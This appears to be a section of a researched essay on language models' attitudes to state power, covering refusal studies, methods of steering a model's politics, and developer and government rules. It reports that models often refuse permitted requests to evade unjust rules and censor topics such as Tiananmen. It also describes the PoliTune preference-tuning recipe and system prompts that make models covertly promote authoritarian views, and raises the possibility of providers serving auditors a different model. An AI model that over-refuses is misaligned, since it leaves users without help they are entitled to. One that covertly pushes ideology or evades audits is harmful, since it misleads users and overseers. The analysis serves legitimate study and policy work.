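Models also refuse when no particular government's sensitivities are involved. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) tested 18 configurations of models from seven families on 1,290 requests for help evading rules set by authorities ranging from national governments to landlords. In most cases, the rule was unjust or absurd, the authority had no right to impose it, officials applied it unfairly, or the user had a good reason for an exception. One user, for example, was a journalist working under authoritarian censorship. In a comparison group, the rules were fair.

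The models declined 75.4% of the requests about flawed rules, counting sympathetic answers that left users unable to do what they had asked about. They still declined 59.6% of the requests that did not call for knowledge that could be dangerous in other hands. Even when they refused, they often recognised the problem with the rule. An AI judge found that 56.5% of the refusals discussed whether the rule deserved to be obeyed, though human reviewers found that the judge overcounted these discussions.

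The fairness of a rule had some effect on the models' answers, since they helped with only 4.2% of the requests to evade fair ones. Requests about flawed rules showed large differences between developers. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 models helped with 8% to 11% of them, and xAI's Grok 4 helped with 58%. But Grok 4 also helped people evade a third of the fair rules, so it was more permissive rather than better at distinguishing fair rules from flawed ones.

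The configurations named GPT-5.4-base and GPT-5.4-mini-base appear to be the ordinary tuned models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, not models that have had only pretraining. GPT-5.4 helped about equally often with reasoning on (9.7%) and off (9.9%), but this comparison can't show whether refusal predates post-training. Pattison and colleagues attribute the refusals to safety training, but they tested no model that lacked it.

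### Caution or deference?

A model might refuse such requests because it has learned to avoid anything that looks risky, or because it treats an authority's wishes as a reason to refuse. Of the four kinds of flawed rule in *Blind Refusal*, the models helped most often (32.9%) when the authority had no right to impose the rule, which is some evidence against simple deference. Models that defer only to authorities they consider legitimate could also show this pattern, but respect for legitimate authority can't be the whole explanation, because the models still declined two-thirds of these requests.

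The Chinese models refuse even to help organise support for a government, so plain loyalty to those in power can't explain their refusals, though deference to a state that distrusts all independent organising could. General caution can't explain why a model would help with a petition in Canada but refuse the same petition in China. Concern for the user might, because organising a petition is more dangerous in some countries than in others.

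The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) found signs of concern about the risks of political dissent. The Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about content, asked ten commercial models, mostly American, to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 34% of these requests for countries that restrict speech and 14% for countries that don't. When models advised against protesting against a restrictive government, they usually cited danger or legal trouble rather than praising the government.

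However, these explanations are weak evidence because a model's account of why it refused is unreliable. Some models cited a policy against criticising named leaders such as Xi Jinping, then wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's lèse-majesté laws when it declined to criticise the Thai king, although the request came from Australia. It might have learned about those laws in pretraining and been trained later to avoid illegal content. The Oversight Board could not determine what caused the refusals or which stage of training they came from.

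Caution plausibly explains most of the American models' refusals, but it explains less of the Chinese models' behavior. Frank reports that Chinese models refused to answer even a plain question about what happened at Tiananmen Square, while Microsoft's Phi-4 refused only provocative wordings. A factual answer about 1989 puts a user at much less risk than a protest plan does, so the Chinese models' refusals look like a restriction on the subject itself. Such a restriction can be crude. Pan and Xu found that DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because inscriptions praising Mao Zedong stand nearby.

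A model can be trained to avoid a subject without learning any general respect for authority. The company may be deferring to regulators by training the model to avoid whatever might trouble them. To test whether the model is instead refusing out of concern for the user, researchers could repeat the requests about China with a user who has moved abroad and wants to organise a protest in their new country. The model should then refuse less often if it was concerned for the user's safety, but about as often as before if it was trained to avoid the subject.

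## How much control do developers have over these attitudes?

A company's control over its model's attitudes to state power can mean three things. Developers can clearly change a model's answers if they try. There is much less evidence that they chose the answers their models now give, or that those answers stay the same when the language, the prompt or the person running the model changes.

### Moving a stance on purpose

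It takes little data to move a small model's politics. Agiza, Mostagir and Reda, in *PoliTune*, showed this in 2024 by pushing Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to the left or the right:

1. They collected posts from Truth Social, a platform with a conservative audience, and from Democratic forums on Reddit.
2. A larger model, Llama 3 70B, threw out posts that were irrelevant or didn't fit the intended ideology.
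3. For each remaining post, the larger model wrote an instruction, an answer that fitted the ideology and an answer that opposed it.
4. DPO trained the small model to prefer the fitting answers.

The right-leaning set had 2,800 entries and the left-leaning set had 2,300, each little more than 1% of the number of prompts in Olmo 3 Think's preference data. The team needed only one GPU because it trained just a small set of added parameters.

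In one right-leaning pair, the instruction is a question about how to find credible sources on geopolitical history. The preferred answer relies on the Heritage Foundation and Fox News, and the rejected one on the New York Times and the BBC. The two answers differ politically, whereas in the standard datasets that Bhatia and colleagues studied, both answers in a pair usually took the same stance.

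GPT-4 scored the trained models' opinions from 0 (strongly left) to 20 (strongly right), and the models also took the Political Compass Test. Training on right-leaning data moved both models right, and training on left-leaning data moved Llama left. Kamal and colleagues found that politically neutral training can also shift compass scores, but that effect is unlikely to explain why Llama moved in opposite directions on the two datasets.

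The study is better evidence of the direction of the shifts than of their size, because Agiza and colleagues report them as graphs without totals, and two of their five opinion questions are identical. The method was also imprecise. After training on left-leaning data, Mistral generated text describing itself as a libertarian.

PoliTune targeted left-right ideology rather than attitudes to state authority. Value Drifts provides newer evidence on authority, showing that DPO on openly authoritarian answers shifted models' stances on government.

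Commercial developers have also deliberately changed models' stances, with side effects. Ball and Hackemann (2026) recount in *Position* that Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers from the chatbot Grok that he disagreed with, and that Grok's tone soon shifted. The changes apparently came through the system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the user's message. One was an instruction to be more "politically incorrect", after which Grok produced antisemitic answers and praised Hitler. Musk could change Grok's stances quickly, but the company evidently did not foresee all the effects.

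### Did developers choose the stance they got?

Bhatia and colleagues' results with WildChat and Alpaca suggest that a model can acquire a political stance that nobody chose. A team that trains its model on example answers from another company's model also takes on whatever that company's raters and guidelines favoured, usually without being able to inspect either. Filtering those answers, as the Olmo 3 team did, removes only the values that the filter's designers thought to look for.

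Raters can pass on a stance even when they try to judge only quality. Suppose that two answers about the postponed election are equally well written, and that raters choose the one opposing postponement 55% of the time. On the usual assumption about how rewards relate to choices, the opposing answer's reward advantage is

ln(0.55 / 0.45) ≈ 0.20

Preference tuning adds this advantage, divided by β, to the model's log-odds. With β at 0.1, the log-odds of opposing postponement rise by 2.0. A model that began evenly split would then oppose postponement about 88% of the time, even though the raters were close to evenly split and nobody asked for a model that favors one side so strongly.

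Real training often stops short of this theoretical result, and the effect disappears if the raters never compare answers with different stances. But a developer could produce the same outcome deliberately. Ball and Hackemann point out that a company can steer a model by selecting sympathetic raters and briefing them carefully. If those raters also split 55 to 45, the finished model would be identical, so no one could tell from its answers whether the developer intended them.

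Developers' published aims help a little in judging whether a model's attitudes are intended. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) tells users that the company's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, can clarify whether a puzzling answer is intentional. When a model departs from the Model Spec, that is some evidence that the behavior was unintended. OpenAI has acknowledged that current models don't yet fully reflect the latest version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

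The document is less useful when a model behaves as described, because outsiders who know the goal still can't tell which data produced the result. A neutral answer might come from training that OpenAI designed for neutrality, or from a dataset that happened to contain many refusals.

### Does a neutral answer mean a neutral model?

A model may represent political differences internally even when its developer has chosen neutrality and its answers are neutral. Tam examined this in Llama 3.1 8B with a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's activations.

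The probe learned to separate Republican from Democratic writing using 190,491 tweets by members of Congress and the tuned model's activations at layer 18 of 32. Given one tweet from each party, it ranked the Republican one higher about 93.5% of the time. It does this by finding a direction in the activations, so that any text receives a score for how far it lies along that direction:

score = activations · partisan direction

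Positive scores resemble Republican tweets and negative scores resemble Democratic ones. Tam then scored both versions of Llama on the same 84 prompts.

| | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest score | −0.500 | −0.011 |
| Highest score | 1.253 | 0.388 |
| Range | 1.753 | About 0.40 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |

The base model's two extremes came from prompts about organisations with a clear political identity. It completed "The Heritage Foundation promotes" in the voice of that conservative think tank and "The ACLU fights for" in the voice of the civil-liberties group. The tuned model described each organisation as an outsider would.

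Tam interprets the results to mean that post-training leaves the partisan structure in place but disconnects it from the text. A steering experiment supports this. Tam added a pattern associated with attacks on Joe Biden to both models' activations while they generated text about federal diversity programmes. The base model's text called the programmes a joke, while the tuned model's text still described what they are designed to do.

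The evidence for a disconnection is weaker than it looks. The probe was trained on the tuned model, so the base model's scores have no reliable partisan meaning, as Tam acknowledges. Without a probe trained on the base model, the study shows that the tuned model has partisan structure but not that this structure survived from pretraining. Tam also notes that steering shifted both models' scores by the same amount, but this would happen with any model, because adding a fixed pattern to the activations always changes the score by a fixed amount.

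In earlier work that Tam draws on, pushing the tuned model along the whole partisan direction still changed its writing and sometimes reversed its stance. The anti-Biden pattern moved the score by at most 1.46, compared with 12 for the whole direction at the same strength. Post-training seems to have made the model harder to push, which is still useful to a developer who wants neutral answers.

The scores also shouldn't be read as attitudes. The tuned model averaged 0.169, on the Republican side of the scale, even though its text was balanced. About two-thirds of that average was a constant that came from the congressional tweets used in the analysis. Much of the rest reflected the text's formal, itemised style, which was more common in Republican tweets.

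These findings cover only one small model and two American parties. A probe for submission to authority might find a different pattern, and Tam's direction may not detect such submission. The study suggests that developers could test whether a model's neutrality will last by checking what happens when a conversation gives it a reason to take sides. Tam suspects that a model's guess about its user's party could be such a reason, but did not test this.

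### What one instruction can change

An operator, a business or other organisation that builds a service on someone else's model, can change the model's answers without training it. To test how much, Einwiller and colleagues gave all 17 models in AuAu a system prompt with instructions to promote authoritarian views covertly.

Fifteen models became more authoritarian. In the open answers, most models went from disagreeing with authoritarian statements to agreeing with them, and Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash changed the most. The rise was also very large on the realistic writing requests. The two exceptions were YandexGPT 5, which did not change significantly, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which became slightly less authoritarian.

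Such instructions shifted the attitudes of all four versions of Olmo 3 7B, so this model was susceptible to them at every stage of its training, including after post-training. Among finished models alone, the attitudes of 12 out of 14 shifted.

These answers show obedience to an operator more than the models' usual attitudes. But users of a political advice service don't see the system prompt, so the distinction makes no practical difference to them. The models' obedience also limits what a developer can promise, because a company could remove every authoritarian lean from its model's default answers and still sell a model that argues for authoritarian rule when a customer asks.

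Einwiller and colleagues conclude from the two exceptions that developers can build in resistance. Claude Haiku 4.5 is good evidence for this because it refused outright. Samway and colleagues had also found that Claude Sonnet 4 barely changed its answers when told to defend government authority, so resistance may be a consistent feature of Anthropic's training. YandexGPT 5's result is harder to interpret because the model answered as before, which is also what a small model that follows system prompts poorly would do. The team can't explain the result.

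An attitude that resists prompting may still change under other conditions. The models that Waight and colleagues audited described China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English, with no special instructions. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can also retrain it. The PoliTune team worked at two American universities and had no part in building Llama or Mistral, so their experiment shows how much control both developers and later users have.

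### Influence from outside the company

The methods available to a developer differ in cost and in how long their effects last. Ball and Hackemann compare them by stage:

| Method | What it requires | Computing power | Ease of change | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering pretraining data | Access to the pretraining pipeline | Very high | Moderate to difficult | Fundamental |
| Post-training | Access to the model's weights | Moderate to high | Moderate | Persistent |
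| System prompts and output filters | Access to the running system | Negligible to moderate | Easy | Superficial |

"Superficial" here means the effect ends when someone removes the prompt or filter. While it lasts, the effect can be larger than any change post-training made to Olmo's attitudes in AuAu.

Of the stages in the table, pretraining is the one that outsiders can least afford to influence by filtering data, but state media can influence it without access to anyone's pipeline. In China, some of this influence on domestic models is deliberate. According to Ball and Hackemann, the Communist Party's newspaper, the People's Daily, developed a "mainstream values corpus" to show what party leaders consider safe training data.

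States can also influence post-training through regulation. Ball and Hackemann cite a report that China's internet regulator requires developers to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers are safe, along with 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must decline. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. A company that has to pass such a test has a strong reason to train for it, although it could also pass with an output filter. Financial Times journalists saw the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, which looked like the work of a filter.

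Ball and Hackemann worry that strict rules in one large market could spread, because companies may prefer one cautious model to separate versions for each country. This is plausible, but the precedent they cite doesn't support it. Google censored its search results for the Chinese market but kept serving uncensored ones elsewhere.

### What developers and governments now ask for

OpenAI, Anthropic and the US government have each stated in writing that they expect models to be politically balanced. Their documents differ on who must follow them, who may change the default and what a model should do when someone is misusing power.

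OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to understand human intentions and values in situations their instructions don't cover. The document organises this guidance around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model within the limits set by both.

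Objectivity remains one of the firmer defaults. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), users and developers may explicitly ask for a particular perspective, but the model must not assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes an example in which a user who once mentioned being a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision on how far courts should defer to government agencies. The model should report what supporters and critics think, without tilting the answer towards the user's party. Tam fears that this situation could bring partisan text back.

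The revised Spec also warns against a model that privately decides "what future society should choose". Under this rule, a model shouldn't campaign for or against democracy on its own initiative. The Spec does limit the use of state power, however. The red lines in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) prohibit using its models to persecute people, conduct mass surveillance or erode participation in civic life, and thezvi reports that the 2026 version leaves them unchanged.

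Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Anthropic wants Claude, by default, to treat contested political questions even-handedly, use neutral terms and generally keep its own opinions to itself, as a civil servant or mediator would. Operators can adjust some of these defaults. But Claude is also meant to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. It is meant to judge legitimacy by whether the process is fair, whether the power remains accountable and whether the actor is operating openly.

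The US government's expectations are narrower. President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, covers models that federal agencies buy. It requires them to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral, and gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. It also bars developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgments in a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

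Because the order says "intentionally", it covers a company that trains a model on PoliTune's preference data. It doesn't obviously cover a company whose raters lean slightly to one side, or one that trains on another model's answers, although the resulting lean could be just as large. A test of the finished model can measure the lean, but it can't show whether the developer intended it.

The postponed election shows how the three documents differ. A model that follows any of them would probably set out the arguments on both sides if asked whether a government may postpone a vote. If an official then asked for help postponing the vote unlawfully and indefinitely, Claude should refuse under Anthropic's constitution because the power is illegitimate. OpenAI's red lines would probably lead to a refusal too, since cancelling elections erodes civic participation. The order's neutrality principle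 doesn't settle the matter, because it concerns ideological judgments in a model's output rather than what people use the model to do.

Government demands for neutrality can be a form of influence. Ball and Hackemann count the Trump administration's pressure on companies to remove instructions about diversity as state influence in a democracy. A defender of the order could answer that any buyer may specify what it wants, and that companies remain free to sell other models to everyone else. This answer is fair if companies keep separate versions. If they change their only model to win federal contracts, all their users get a model that follows the government's definition of neutrality.

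### Do alignment methods help censors?

Developers can use the same alignment methods to make a model follow anyone's values. Ball and Hackemann argue that researchers are therefore building tools for censorship as well as safety. Training that teaches a model to refuse questions about bomb-making can also teach it to refuse questions about a massacre. Ball and Hackemann define misuse of these methods as violating internationally recognised human rights or serving a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can't see or contest the decision.

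They don't want alignment research to stop, because models without safeguards can help criminals and harm vulnerable users. But they consider a libertarian argument for stopping it. On this view, adults should decide for themselves what to read, and jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions) work like the private networks people use to evade internet censorship. Research that makes models harder to jailbreak would then remove a protection from people living under repressive governments.

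Others think the risk is exaggerated. Governments that want to censor AI can simply ban foreign models, as China has done, and courts in liberal democracies can stop governments from dictating a model's political answers. Ball and Hackemann reply that such protection depends on a strong rule of law and the technical ability to check compliance. It may also fail against companies, since in the United States the constitutional right to free speech may protect a private developer that manipulates its own model.

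It is less clear how much new research adds to what censors can already do. PoliTune needed one GPU and a method published in 2023, and a list of banned keywords needs even less. The strongest argument that research helps censors is that it could make censorship more precise. A crude filter annoys users by blocking even travel advice about the Great Wall, while an accurate classifier could remove only the criticism without users noticing.

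The same methods can also protect people from political manipulation. Claude Haiku 4.5's refusal to promote authoritarian views presumably came from training, so weaker alignment methods might have left it as easy to misuse as the other models. Such training can help when the threat comes from an operator, but it does little against a developer, who can retrain the model, or a government that can compel the developer. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should refuse even Anthropic's illegitimate requests, but Anthropic writes the constitution and could change it.

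Making models harder to retrain would likewise stop both a censor from altering a model that discusses Tiananmen freely and a dissident from repairing one that doesn't. Whether this favours free expression therefore depends mostly on who trained the model and whether users can switch to another. For this reason, Ball and Hackemann recommend keeping several competing developers in the market. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) also opposes concentrating control of AI among a few. But competition among a few large companies with similar data and training would offer less protection than their number suggests.

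### Responsibility, disclosure and testing by stage

A developer can be responsible for a stance it didn't intend. If independent tests show that a model favours one government, and the developer releases the next version with the same training data, it has at least decided to accept the result. Operators are responsible for their own instructions, but developers share that responsibility where they could have trained the model to refuse them. A developer that releases open weights can't supervise later users, but it can publish its own test results so that others can tell whether a modified copy's stance has changed.

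Disclosure should match the ways in which a stance can enter a model:

| Stage | What would help outsiders find the source of a stance |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | Sources by language, and the filters that removed political text |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Which people or models wrote the example answers |
| Preference tuning | Instructions to raters, and how often the two answers took different sides |
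| Deployment | System prompts, output filters and the dates when they changed |

Ball and Hackemann note that the EU's AI Act already requires developers to disclose training methods and data to the authorities, and they would give independent auditors access too. The US order lets vendors show that they are open about ideological judgments by disclosing system prompts, specifications and evaluations. Those documents would have revealed the instruction that changed Grok, but not a lean that came from borrowed example answers.

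Companies could also test each stage themselves, since they normally save copies of a model during training. They could put the same questions to the base model and to the copies saved after SFT, preference tuning and RLVR, which would show where a stance first appears without releasing any weights. The tests should use several languages, report neutral answers separately and repeat the final round with hostile system prompts. Base models would still need prompts suited to continuing text.

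Outside audits remain necessary because a company has little reason to publish an embarrassing result. They must also be repeated because a provider can replace a commercial model or change its system prompt without notice. A provider could in principle even serve one model to people who look like auditors and another to everyone else. Einwiller and colleagues see no evidence that any company does this, but they took no steps to hide who they were.
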